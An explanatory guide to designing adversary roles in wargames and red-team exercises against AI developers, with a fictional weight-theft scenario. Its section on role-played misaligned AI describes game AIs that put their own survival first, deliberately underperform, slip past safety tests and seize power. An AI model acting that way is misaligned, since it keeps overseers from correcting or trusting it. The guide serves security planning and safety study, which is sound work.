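# Designing adversary roles in crisis simulations and red-team exercises against AI developers

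## What an adversary role is and which exercises use one

An adversary role is the part in an exercise that pursues aims opposed to those of the main players. Armies have staffed such roles since the early nineteenth century, and businesses, emergency services and universities now run similar games. Companies that build advanced AI have good reason to do the same, because they hold things that governments and criminals may want to steal or damage. An exercise lets them find out who has the authority to shut down a data centre before a real theft happens.

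The main players, called blue players, are the people whose decisions or defences the exercise studies or trains. A red cell is a team that plays the adversary inside a game. The organisers form the white cell, which runs the exercise and carries information between the sides. The white cell also decides whether a move succeeds and what follows from it, a procedure called adjudication.

### Wargames, crisis simulations, tabletops and live tests

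The NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences, in a setting where failure does no harm. A wargame therefore need not involve armies. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) gives decisions the same emphasis, and does not use an older NATO definition because it omits the players' decisions. NATO's handbook also distinguishes wargames from exercises in the narrow sense, which test how well people follow their training and procedures. People often blur the two, but the difference matters when designing an adversary, because unexpected actions may spoil a test of procedure but are usually what the organisers of a wargame want.

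A crisis simulation is a wargame about an emergency, in which the moves are mostly messages, negotiations and orders from leaders. In the lecture *Political Gaming*, Bloomfield (1959), a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), observed that victory means little in such games and that human factors decide them, whereas material factors decide traditional war games. An AI developer might use a crisis simulation to rehearse the week after a foreign government obtains its best model.

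In a tabletop exercise, participants say how they would respond to an unfolding scenario without touching a real system. The closest equivalent in NATO's handbook is the seminar game, a led discussion without formal adjudication. The adversary often appears only through injects, which are news, intelligence or damage that the white cell presents to players at set times.

A live red-team exercise is an authorised attempt to deceive an organisation's staff or break into its buildings or systems, as a chosen attacker would. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) lists network intrusion, tests of physical access, and deceiving staff through phishing and impersonation among the methods these teams use. The exercise tests real staff and security measures, and only the attacker's identity and the final harm are simulated.

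| Exercise | What is real | What is simulated | Blue players | Adversary role | White cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wargame | The players' decisions | Forces, events and consequences | Teams with goals of their own | Usually a red cell | Carries moves between sides and adjudicates |
| Crisis simulation | Decisions, argument, pressure of time | The emergency and the world outside the room | Leaders and their advisers | A red cell, or messages from the organisers | Supplies the rest of the world and adjudicates |
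| Tabletop exercise | The discussion and the organisation's own plans | Everything that happens | Staff or managers in their own jobs | Mostly injects | Leads the discussion and hands out injects |
| Live red-team exercise | People, buildings, systems, defences | The attacker's identity and the final harm | Defenders, often without warning | Authorised testers | A few insiders who know of the test and can stop it |

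Computers can help with any of these without changing what kind of exercise it is. But if software makes all the decisions on every side, NATO's handbook classes the exercise as simulation-assisted analysis rather than a wargame.

### Three activities called red teaming

The term "red teaming" causes confusion because different communities use it differently. Soldiers and security testers use it for playing an enemy. Defence planners also use it for criticising their own side's plans. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), a red team's purpose is to challenge an organisation's plans, ideas and assumptions, and it need not imitate anyone. The handbook uses "red cell" for a team that adopts an adversary's viewpoint or persona, and notes that people often confuse the two. NATO Allied Command Transformation raises a similar concern and advises organisers to drop colours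 and name each team after whoever it represents, because a single "red" cell can lump together factions with quite different aims and methods.

AI companies added a third use of red teaming, which mostly means prompting a model to find out whether it will produce false or harmful answers. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 unless they came from the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming event up to that time. They think the practice is too narrow because it examines the model and neglects the people, data and organisation around it. They want to restore what they take to be the original idea, an exercise in critical thinking. But the history they give starts with Prussian officers who used red pieces for the enemy and continues with Cold War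 games in which red stood for the Soviet Union, so playing an enemy looks like the older sense. They are right that the practice is too narrow, since a developer could test a model's answers for months without learning whether an outsider could steal a copy of it.

An exercise needs an adversary role only if someone plays an enemy. Live red-team exercises need one because their testers work towards an attacker's goals. In practice, playing an enemy overlaps somewhat with criticising a plan, since a red cell's successful attack also serves as criticism of the plan it beat. The UK Ministry of Defence's wargaming handbook describes wargaming and red teaming as "sister" techniques, neither one a branch of the other.

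### From Kriegsspiel to the Cold War

Modern wargaming began in Prussia, where an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for playing out tactical manoeuvres under the title Kriegsspiel, German for wargame. Majumdar and colleagues date the Prussian army's adoption of the game to 1812. The British handbook dates it to 1824, when General von Müffling, chief of the general staff, saw a demonstration and introduced the game to the army. The later date looks safer because it is tied to a named event. Other armies copied the technique, and one of its clearest successes came from playing the enemy's side of the problem. Between 1942 and 1945 the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit ran games in which players acting as escort commanders saw the board through a restrictive screen and could not see the German submarines' tracks. The first series explored how a submarine might best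 approach a convoy at night. It led to the theory, which proved correct, that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships instead of firing from outside. In 1950 Admiral Nimitz told the US Naval War College that its games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. The remark needs some discount because he was addressing the college, but the exception is instructive because the players had not visualised those tactics and no opponent in the game room had used them.

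According to Bloomfield, Germany and Japan were the first countries known to have gamed politics along with war, a generation before American scholars did. From the early 1930s, Germany's Wehrmacht Academy held yearly games that brought together officers, politicians and businessmen. One was about how to deal with Poland without provoking France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations. In the summer of 1941, the Japanese gamed their coming attack on the United States and correctly predicted some of the proposals the Americans later made.

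The American version took shape in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs two rival designs from RAND's archives. In the mathematicians' version, players jointly managed nineteen countries with simplified economies, and each could see much of the others' boards. The social scientists, including Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, considered this hopelessly unrealistic and built a game with no prescribed list of moves, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. In the last round, the Soviet team consisted of an American diplomat and two RAND specialists. Teams secretly submitted written moves to referees, who ruled on whether each move was feasible and could leak some or all of it, or false information, to the other side. The Soviet team had to do what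 it judged Moscow would do, while the American team could try any strategy it thought best. Another group played "nature" and introduced events that no government controls, such as famines, inventions and the deaths of important people. In a present-day game, the American team would be called the blue players, the Soviet team the red cell, and the referees and the "nature" group the white cell.

Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, valued political games for teaching, for testing strategies before they were used in real events, and for finding questions that needed research. According to a footnote in the journal text, every player had spent time in the country he represented and knew many members of its ruling groups. Bloomfield, who took up the design at MIT, still doubted that "culture-bound Americans" would react as the people they were imitating, and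 suggested recruiting nationals of the country in question. The same doubt applies to any group of engineers playing a foreign intelligence service.

### Script, people or software

RAND's mathematicians had hoped to test strategies scientifically, which required a game they could repeat. Emery recounts that Robert Specht, a mathematician there, saw that realism soon made a game too complicated to repeat, and that making it simple enough meant losing the realism. Anyone who has to fill an adversary role faces a similar trade-off between an enemy who behaves the same way every time and one who responds to what the other side does.

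A scripted adversary's moves are written before play begins. Every group of blue players faces the same theft at the same hour, so the organisers can compare groups, and NATO's handbook recommends scripted injects when organisers want more control. But a script can't adapt to what the players do. Suppose it has a thief copying files at noon, and the players disconnect the servers at eleven. The white cell must then either improvise or rule that the disconnection failed, which players resent. The British handbook warns designers of training games against fixing events so firmly in advance that they constrain players' decisions.

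In free play, a red cell chooses its moves in response to the other side. William McCarty Little of the US Navy wrote in 1912 that the whole power of wargames came from having "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room" waiting to exploit every mistake. Because both sides react to each other, no two games come out alike. The UK Ministry of Defence lists this among the limits of wargaming and cautions against drawing lessons from a single run, which can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. If a red cell steals a developer's model once, the defenders learn of a route but not how often it would work.

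Software can fall almost anywhere between free-form and rigid games. A program with fixed rules and no element of chance always gives the same answer to the same move. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) proposed a compromise in which one person plays against a computer under "quasi-rigid" rules. Critics called free-form games unscientific because nobody could replicate them, while rigid games generally gave players no way to explore a branch that the designer had left out. A language model offers a different compromise. It can reply in plain prose to a move that no designer listed, and organisers can run it many times at little cost, though it may reply differently each time.

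Most real exercises mix these approaches. RAND's rules allowed the referee to return to an earlier move and play a different sequence from it, which made possible some of the comparison between sequences that free play gives up. *The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) describes the MIT game of September 1960, in which two teams of seven played the United States and the Soviet Union with no direct contact. Both teams kept steering away from the military confrontation that the organisers wanted to study, so the umpires moved the clock forward overnight and presented each side with an unacceptable loss of position unless it at least considered sending troops. This kept the game on its subject but made the confrontation poor evidence of what the teams would have done if left alone. Organisers restrain red cells for similar reasons and can lose credibility by doing so, as those of Millennium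 Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise, did.

The purpose of the exercise should determine the kind of adversary. A company that wants to compare how six shifts of its security staff handle the same intrusion needs a scripted one. To find a weakness nobody has thought of, it needs people with time to look, and perhaps software to try variations.

### What an adversary may want from an AI developer

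The obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored as very large computer files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer seeing how they use it. A thief with some skill can also train away the model's safeguards. The developer still has the original, so it may not notice the theft for a while, and nobody can reliably get a copy back. An intruder who can alter the weights or the training data might also sabotage the model, leaving the developer selling one with a hidden fault.

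Research methods take up little space. They include training recipes, unpublished results and the long record of what did not work, and much of this is in people's heads, where access controls can't protect it. Computing capacity, by contrast, consists of chips, buildings, cooling and electricity. An adversary may want to use it for their own work or stop it from running. An adversary can also hurt the developer publicly through its deployed services, the products that customers use and build on, by taking them offline, reading the data customers have entrusted to them, or demanding money not to do either.

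An adversary can also bribe, deceive, recruit or threaten staff, who hold passwords, badges and the authority to approve exceptions. The adversary may be an employee, or an AI system that works inside the company and would start with whatever access its ordinary duties require.

These targets do not all suit the same exercise. Testers can try to remove a harmless stand-in file from the servers that hold the weights, or try to talk their way past reception. Testers may not threaten an engineer's family, and few companies will let them cut the power to a working data centre, so coercion and heavy sabotage belong in a tabletop exercise or a crisis simulation. The attacker's capability matters as much as the target, because a defence that stops a petty criminal may barely slow an intelligence service. Security planners grade attackers from amateurs up to the best-resourced states.

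## Writing the adversary's profile: states, criminals, insiders and AI systems

An adversary profile is a written description of an adversary's aims, resources, knowledge, limits and tolerance for risk. Designers should decide what the exercise is for before they write one, because the purpose usually rules out most adversaries. If a developer wants to know whether its night shift would notice someone copying the model weights, a competent criminal group will do. If it wants to know when the chief executive should call the government, the thief has to be someone a government would care about, which probably means another state.

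Picking the most dangerous adversary without first writing a profile can waste the exercise. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concluded that no developer could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that some of the missing defences might take five years to build. The outcome of a live test against such an attacker is therefore already known. A tabletop exercise set on the morning after the theft can still be useful, because it doesn't test whether the theft succeeds.

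### What goes into a profile

The profile should give the reason for the adversary's aim, because "steal the weights" alone is too vague. A state that wants to run the model for its own analysts needs a complete copy and would like the theft to stay secret for years. A gang that wants a ransom has to make itself known, and may do just as well with half a copy if it can convincingly bluff that it has the rest.

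The success condition restates the adversary's aim as an event the white cell can check, such as a working copy of the weights on a computer the adversary controls, with no alarm for thirty days. It should cover use as well as possession. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen training recipe is worth little to anyone who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use it, although such a thief might sell it to someone better equipped. The profile of an adversary who plans to sell should therefore include a buyer.

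Limits on money, people and time stop the adversary from attempting everything at once. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a game designer describes a playtest of The Endgame, in which about forty people played AI companies, governments, investors and the public over three rounds. The game had no resource rules, so a team playing China could announce a cyberattack on the United States, and players had no way to guess what the game master would allow. A budget is crude, but with one, a red cell that has spent most of its money on one route into the target knows it can't afford another.

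Prior access is whatever access the adversary has on the first day, such as a contract with one of the company's suppliers or a friend on the staff. Knowledge is harder to write, because the designers usually know the company's real defences and unintentionally give the adversary that knowledge. They can reduce this problem by listing each thing the adversary knows and how it found out. A conference talk or an old job advertisement is a believable source, and if the designers can't name a source for a fact, the adversary shouldn't know it. The list should also contain at least one false belief, because real attackers get things wrong.

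Written decision rules describe an adversary's risk tolerance better than words like "cautious" and "aggressive", which every red cell will read differently. For example, the adversary pauses if it thinks the chance of public exposure is above one in five, or it will sacrifice a recruited employee but never one of its own officers.

The last part of the profile lists what the adversary will not do. Designers should keep this list separate from the rules that protect participants. A criminal gang may avoid violence because it attracts police, whereas testers are banned from threatening employees' families in order to protect those families. If both limits appear on the same list, the company's staff may conclude that real enemies don't threaten families either.

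The same fields work for every kind of exercise. Designers of a live test should fill them in from intelligence about actual attackers. If a language model plays the adversary, it would receive them as its prompt. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), which tests an AI-powered state in a wargame, includes "institutional influences" among the things to model. Designers of any state adversary should model these too, because agencies compete with one another and their directors have careers to protect.

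### RAND's five levels of attacker

RAND's "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5, give designers standard figures for an adversary's money, people and time, so they don't have to guess wildly. The researchers developed the levels with experts, and interviewed 32 experts for the study as a whole, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. Each level has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system that can withstand attacks at that level.

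| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional experience of security | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 can likely stop them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 can likely stop most of them |
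| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has access | SL3 can likely stop them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, including specialists in espionage and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | SL4 can likely stop most of them |
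| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | One could plausibly claim that SL5 stops most of them |

The figures describe a single operation, so the same state can appear at two levels. RAND estimates that the top countries can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. The names are only examples, and the definition takes precedence where the two conflict.

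The OC4 budget of $10 million for a hundred people over a year comes to $100,000 each, which leaves little after salaries. That is more plausible for an intelligence service, which reuses tools and access it has already paid for. RAND warns that pricing an attack from scratch overstates what it costs such a service. A white cell should therefore not make a state red cell buy equipment that the real service would already have.

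To match defences to attackers, RAND listed 38 methods of stealing weights. Experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation at each level was to succeed with it against an average technology company with basic protection. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which attackers had a realistic chance of using the method it blocks. Because the scores cover only one operation, they understate a campaign's chance of success. If each attempt has a one-in-twenty chance of working and the adversary makes twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The profile should therefore state how many attempts the adversary can make.

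The estimates for OC4 and OC5 are less certain than those for OC1 to OC3. RAND's experts agreed much less about what attackers at the two upper levels can do, and many of those with national security experience told the researchers that the public never hears of the vast majority of the best-resourced attacks. The figures for these levels are informed judgement, and a designer with better information about a particular service should use it.

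#### From weights to research insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, extended the scheme from weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They kept the five levels of attacker and wrote a new set of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which add to the defences for weights. A company can aim for different levels for each, so it might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights.

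Even if a company keeps its weights on a few guarded servers, someone may overhear an insight on a phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack. Six are specific to insights, including approaching former employees, coaxing secrets out of people in conversation, and reading screens over their shoulders. The experts at their 2025 workshop consistently gave human spying the highest priority. They also judged several methods feasible for the weakest attackers, including using exposed passwords and deceiving staff, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

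An adversary who wants research methods needs fewer network specialists and more people who go to conferences than one who wants model weights. A designer therefore can't take a profile written for stealing weights and change only the target.

#### Means and intent

RAND defines the levels by the resources and capabilities available to an operation, combining funding, skill, staffing, access and infrastructure in one scale. But the levels also reflect some intent. For the same state, the difference between OC4 and OC5 is partly how badly it wants the target. When scoring, the experts also considered whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks.

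But the experts were scoring attackers who had already decided to steal the weights, and for states RAND mostly assumed a foreign government trying to steal them secretly. A government that wanted to wreck a training run, or that didn't mind being found out, could have the same hundred people and ten million dollars and behave quite differently. The designer can therefore take the money, people and time, and some of the prior access, from OC4, but still has to write what the adversary wants, how much risk it accepts and where it stops.

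### The insider

RAND puts insiders at OC3 alongside criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though it acknowledges that the defences overlap only partly. The grouping is unhelpful for an exercise because an employee already has the access a syndicate must gain, but may lack its skills and money. Some insiders don't need to break into anything because they are lawfully allowed to read the secret they pass on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still count this as unauthorised because their definition depends on the transfer.

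An insider's profile should therefore start with the person's job. It should list what they can open alone, what needs a colleague's approval, and how much they know about how their own work is monitored. It should also describe an ordinary week, because the blue players can only spot odd behaviour if they know what is normal. At the higher insight levels, companies divide their secrets into compartments so that no single employee can get access to all of them, and the designer has to decide which compartment the insider works in.

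Motive matters more with an insider than with a criminal gang, which usually wants money. The RAND catalogue of methods includes bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", in which an outside organisation gets its own person hired. A planted employee is trained and patient, and may do nothing suspicious for two years. Someone under extortion may be frightened and half hoping for a way out, so a private conversation with a sympathetic manager could end the attack. A dismissed engineer with a grudge may act within the week. Blue players who learn to look for one of these may well miss the others, so a company with time for several exercises should vary the motive.

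Careless people, such as a researcher who talks too freely at a conference, have no aims opposed to the company's. The designer should therefore list them among the adversary's opportunities rather than cast them as adversaries.

If a state recruits an employee, the exercise needs a profile for each, because they want different things. The employee wants to stay out of prison, but the state's intelligence service cares about that only until it has the model weights.

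Designers should base the insider on a job title and a set of permissions, never on a recognisable colleague. Nationality is a poor basis for the character's motive. Staff who see themselves in the character will not cooperate afterwards with the security team, which depends on them to report concerns.

RAND excludes insiders from the threats that SL2 addresses, but calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company at SL2 that runs an insider exercise should expect to lose and plan the discussion with that in mind.

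### Mirror-imaging

People who write an adversary's profile tend to give the adversary their own reasoning, a mistake known as mirror-imaging. Executives, for example, invent attackers who plan by financial quarter. Engineers invent attackers who value technically clever intrusions, so they overlook the attacker who bribes a cleaner.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about soundproofing and shielded rooms, perhaps partly because of their professional backgrounds. Some who came from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. Each group may have been right about the attackers it knew, but a profile written by only one group would have left out something the other took seriously.

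Bloomfield's remedy for the Cold War games was to recruit nationals of the country being portrayed. An AI developer can similarly hire former intelligence officers, or investigators who have spent years on a particular kind of criminal. But their knowledge goes out of date, and people who have left a country or a service sometimes have a grievance against it, so it is better to have them critique a draft profile than write it alone.

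Other remedies take little effort. Designers can write down who inside the adversary's organisation ordered the operation and who gets the blame if it fails, which tends to produce decisions the designers would not have made. They can ask whether comparable attackers ran or pressed on after being discovered. Members of the red cell can also write down what they would do in the adversary's place before they see the profile. If the profile leads to the same answer at every point, the designers have probably based it on themselves.

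Designers can also overcorrect by writing an adversary who doesn't care about losses and never makes a mistake. This also fails to portray a foreign mind, and players can't learn much from an adversary whose behaviour has no reasons they could discover.

### An adversary without precedent

These remedies help much less with an AI system that pursues its own aims against its developer. Such a system is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developer intended. Nobody has yet encountered one as capable as those usually portrayed in these exercises, so organisers cannot hire someone with inside knowledge of how it would act. They can write its part in advance, as with the rogue AI in the Robot Insurgency scenario of RAND's *Infinite Potential*, or ask a person to play it.

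The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, does the latter. In the forecast, AI systems become better than the best human researchers at building their successors, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The forecast has two endings, and the exercise lets players look for others. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI, describes about a dozen players around a conference table, including one playing the US president, one playing a chief of staff and one man representing everyone who works on AI safety. A facilitator from the project guided the game. Each thirty-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace of the forecast.

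Before play, Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values. The character was an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival whenever that conflicted with what was right for humanity. This is a good model for the aim in an adversary's profile because it is short and makes clear which goal takes priority when two conflict. In another session, the player drew the AI's goals from a distribution that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two.

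When the AI's goals are set by chance and hidden, the other players have to judge it by its behaviour, and they may trust a hostile AI or distrust an aligned one. If organisers always made the AI hostile, the other players would know it and would treat every offer of help as a trick. In one game, as a player retold it, the Western AI was aligned but the other players did not know. Whenever they tried to draw out its full abilities, it told them that it was deliberately underperforming, and they were horrified. The player explained afterwards that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition. In another game, every AI was misaligned, and they all more or less refused to build more powerful successors because they doubted that they could control them.

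The AI's limits affect the game as much as its goals, so a designer needs to specify more than a desire for power. Thomas Kwa took part in a session whose AI sought power but observed some ethical constraints. The American companies' safety tests missed it because they mainly targeted flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway. The AI also aimed to follow its developer's written rules, for which the players used OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Those rules led it to put principles such as human rights above obedience to its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. When a power struggle broke out inside an American company, it became important who physically controlled the computers and wrote that prompt.

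The Endgame had no profile for its AI, which was played by a team of three, so some of the playtesters could not tell whether the team represented a superintelligent system or criminals misusing a powerful model. The designer who wrote about the playtest suggests having the AI players begin almost as spectators, gain abilities as companies release better models, and keep those abilities secret from everyone else.

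#### Can a person play something cleverer than a person?

Adler acknowledges that he is not a superintelligence and that a real one could probably think of better plans than any of his. Someone commenting on the Endgame essay proposed giving the role to an online crowd, which could do far more work than the people in the room but would still be limited to ideas that people have.

Organisers can also give the AI player special powers, so that the player doesn't have to be as clever as the AI. For example, the player can say that the AI tries to persuade a minister, and the facilitator can rule that it succeeds without anyone having to write a persuasive speech. This keeps the game moving, but the outcome then depends on the facilitator's estimate of what the AI's intelligence could achieve.

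Defenders of the format argue more persuasively that a human player sets a lower limit on how well the AI can plan. If the blue players lose to an AI with human plans, they would presumably lose to one with better plans. This holds only if the facilitator's rulings about the AI's powers were realistic, and a victory over Adler would not show that anyone could beat a superintelligence. For an AI developer, the difficulty is smaller than it sounds, because many of the decisions worth rehearsing, such as who may shut down a suspect model, come early, when a person can still play the AI fairly well.

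#### Do the assumptions fix the result?

Someone who had played both The Endgame and the AI Futures exercise responded to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* with a complaint. The player wanted to trust the simulation to respond accurately to inventive strategies, but felt that both games relied on quick rulings by a busy game master.

Kwa's experience raises a larger worry about the starting conditions. In an earlier game, the American government was unusually alarmed and competent and led an international pause in AI development, and the humans won easily. In the later game, China was the alarmed and competent player, the others behaved as most people expect them to, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence to bargain with, and little time, because the scenario began about nine months before superintelligence. The AIs were also extremely persuasive, and Kwa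 was not sure that real ones would be. Another critic questioned the number of separate AIs in the game, since he expected thousands or millions with different goals. An organiser replied that the game did include very many, but that the five largest groups controlled something like 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people.

The assumptions matter a great deal, but comparing two starting conditions can still be informative as long as nobody treats either result as a forecast. The set-up also didn't determine everything. One of the organisers thought China could have played more boldly and wanted to try again.

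Running more games reduces the role of luck, and *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, another role-playing exercise about competition in AI. But repetition can't correct an assumption that all the games share. One way to deal with that is to vary the assumption by rolling dice, as AI Futures does for the AI's goals. Organisers could also roll for how persuasive the AI is and when it becomes dangerous. If the humans lost on nearly every roll, it would be much harder to attribute the result to the set-up.

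### A worked example: Sorvia and Larkfield

Larkfield is a fictional AI developer with 900 employees and one very good model. Its directors want to know whether the company would notice a patient attempt to steal the model's weights and, if so, who would take the model offline. They choose a two-day tabletop exercise with a red cell. The adversary is the Office of Technical Research, a second-tier intelligence service in the fictional country of Sorvia, which has plenty of engineers but is short of advanced chips because of foreign export controls. The designers place the operation at OC4.

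| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Run Larkfield's model inside Sorvia for intelligence analysis. Sorvia has enough chips to run such a model but not to train one. |
| Condition for success | A complete, working copy on Sorvian computers within twelve months, and no confirmation of the theft by Larkfield for sixty days afterwards. |
| Money | $10 million for this operation. Tools the Office already owns are free. |
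| People | 100: sixty technical staff, twenty-five who recruit and manage human sources, fifteen for analysis, travel and cover companies. |
| Time | Twelve months, played as six rounds of two months. |
| Prior access | None inside Larkfield. A cover company already does business with one of Larkfield's suppliers. |
| Knowledge | Conference talks, job advertisements, public building plans, and conversations with an engineer who left eighteen months ago. The Office wrongly believes that all the weights are in one data centre. |
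| Risk tolerance | Accepts suspicion but not proof. Pauses if it puts the chance of public exposure above one in five. In the last two months the limit rises to one in three. |
| Will not do | Injure anyone or damage Larkfield's equipment. The Office hopes to steal next year's model as well. |
| Institutional pressures | The director has promised the model to the president by the end of the year. Military intelligence would enjoy seeing the operation fail. |

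The red and white cells both receive this table. The white cell also has the truth about the two data centres and a separate list of rules for the participants. Larkfield's managers, who are the blue players, see none of this.

Suppose that by the third round the Office has recruited a Larkfield systems engineer who is in debt. Larkfield then announces a routine audit. A red cell with no profile would probably hurry, because it has only two days and its players want to attempt the theft. The Office's officers put the chance of exposure at one in four, which is above the limit in their profile, so they stop. Larkfield's managers see nothing unusual for two rounds, and the white cell can watch whether they drop the precautions they took in the spring. In the sixth round the limit rises, and the officers can make the attempt at the same estimated risk.

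The engineer has his own profile. He has access to the storage system but needs a second person's approval to move a large file. He thinks he is working for a commercial rival and has never heard of the Office. He will not involve a colleague, and he will confess if a manager asks him in private whether something is wrong. The Office knows about his debts but not his willingness to confess, which gives Larkfield a non-technical way to win.

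In the first draft, Larkfield's security staff had the Office strike in the week before a product launch, when Larkfield's engineers would be busiest. A former intelligence officer who read the draft pointed out that the launch hardly mattered to Sorvia. Sorvia's important deadline was the end of the year, because of the director's promise. The designers therefore shifted the pressure to that deadline and made the Office's limit on risk rise as it approached.

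Small changes to the table produce different exercises. If Sorvia wanted to set Larkfield back instead of copying its model, its money and staff could stay the same, but it would no longer refuse to damage equipment and would have much less need for secrecy. If the target were Larkfield's training methods, the engineer could memorize them and would need nobody's approval to take them out. Because Sorvia lacks the chips to use the methods, it would have to find a buyer. The white cell would also need a new condition for success, since nobody can check whether Sorvia has received an idea.

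Larkfield believes it has reached SL3 on RAND's scale, one level below what it would need to stop most operations like this one. The designers therefore expect the Office to get in, and they have set aside most of the second day for what the managers do once they suspect a break-in.

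## Scripted adversaries: storylines, injects and branches

Larkfield's exercise needs a team to play the Office for two days, and a busy company may not be able to spare the people. The designers could instead script the Office and have a moderator reveal the effects to the managers a piece at a time. The same moderator could repeat the exercise the following week with different managers.

### How designers build a script

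A script includes a storyline, hidden from the players, that sets out everything the adversary does, including actions nobody notices. Some of these actions leave traces, such as a log entry or an employee who seems nervous, and the injects show those traces to the players. Moderators need the storyline as well as the injects to answer players' questions. If a player asks whether the account in a log entry was also active last week, a moderator who has only the injects must invent an answer, which may contradict a later inject.

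Designers will find it easiest to work backwards. They pick the decisions they want to watch, work out what evidence would force each one, and then decide what the adversary did to leave that evidence. This can make the adversary behave strangely for the sake of the lesson, so designers should then read the storyline from the beginning and check each action against the adversary's profile.

An inject should leave sensible people disagreeing about what to do. If participants learn only that hackers have stolen some files, everyone will agree to investigate. The choice is harder if the company may still be losing files and can stop the loss only by disconnecting its customers. The organisers may then discover that nobody in the room has the authority to decide.

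The table lists four injects from a possible two-hour script for Larkfield. The story covers two weeks near the end of the Office's year, and the engineer is the one whose debts the Office has exploited.

| What the adversary does | Trace it leaves | Inject | Decision | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer tries to move a large file without a colleague's approval | A refused request in the storage log | Day 1: an analyst reports the refusal. The engineer says he picked the wrong folder. | Accept the explanation or question a trusted colleague? | If a manager asks him in private whether something is wrong, he confesses, and the Office has to rely on the supplier. |
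| The Office uses its cover company to get into a supplier's account | The supplier's account is active at odd hours | Day 5: the supplier asks for two more nights of maintenance work | Agree, or put off repairs to the cooling system? | If the managers refuse, the Office starts copying later and has less time. |
| The Office starts copying the weights | Slightly more outgoing traffic than usual | Day 9: network staff report the rise, which may come from a new backup job | Disconnect the servers, and the customers with them, or wait until someone is sure? | If the managers disconnect, the Office has only part of the model. |
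| The Office reports its success to the president | A friendly government hears of it | Day 14: an official passes on a secret report that Sorvia has Larkfield's model | Tell customers, with no proof? | The report mentions a working copy or an incomplete one, depending on day 9. |

The first branch took almost no work, because the engineer's willingness to confess was already in his profile. The last inject changes by only a few words, but the managers can see from them that their decision on day 9 made a difference.

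### The American and French exercises

In June 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, working through an incident that involved an AI-enabled system. The aim was to improve how government and industry respond together.

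In *Thoughts*, a short commentary on the exercise, Lucas praised how CISA ran it but considered "information sharing" too broad a problem to discuss usefully. A cloud provider and a seller of security products hold different data and face different risks, and some organisations in such a group compete with one another. Lucas suggested that they may already have the means to share information but think the risks outweigh the benefits. An inject can test that suggestion by giving one player a fact that another needs, along with a good reason to withhold it.

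The same weakness appears in the opening of a tabletop exercise that ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, prepared for the 2025 Paris AI summit. In the first inject of the moderators' copy, *Situation Information file & guiding questions*, a researcher finds a flaw in Alfred, a free office assistant that can search a user's documents and send emails. Moderators then ask how AI suppliers and their clients could better share information about such flaws. Players are unlikely to argue against better sharing. They would have more to discuss if they had to decide whether Alfred's maker, NeuralForge, should warn its clients that afternoon, before it has a fix, even though the warning might tip off attackers.

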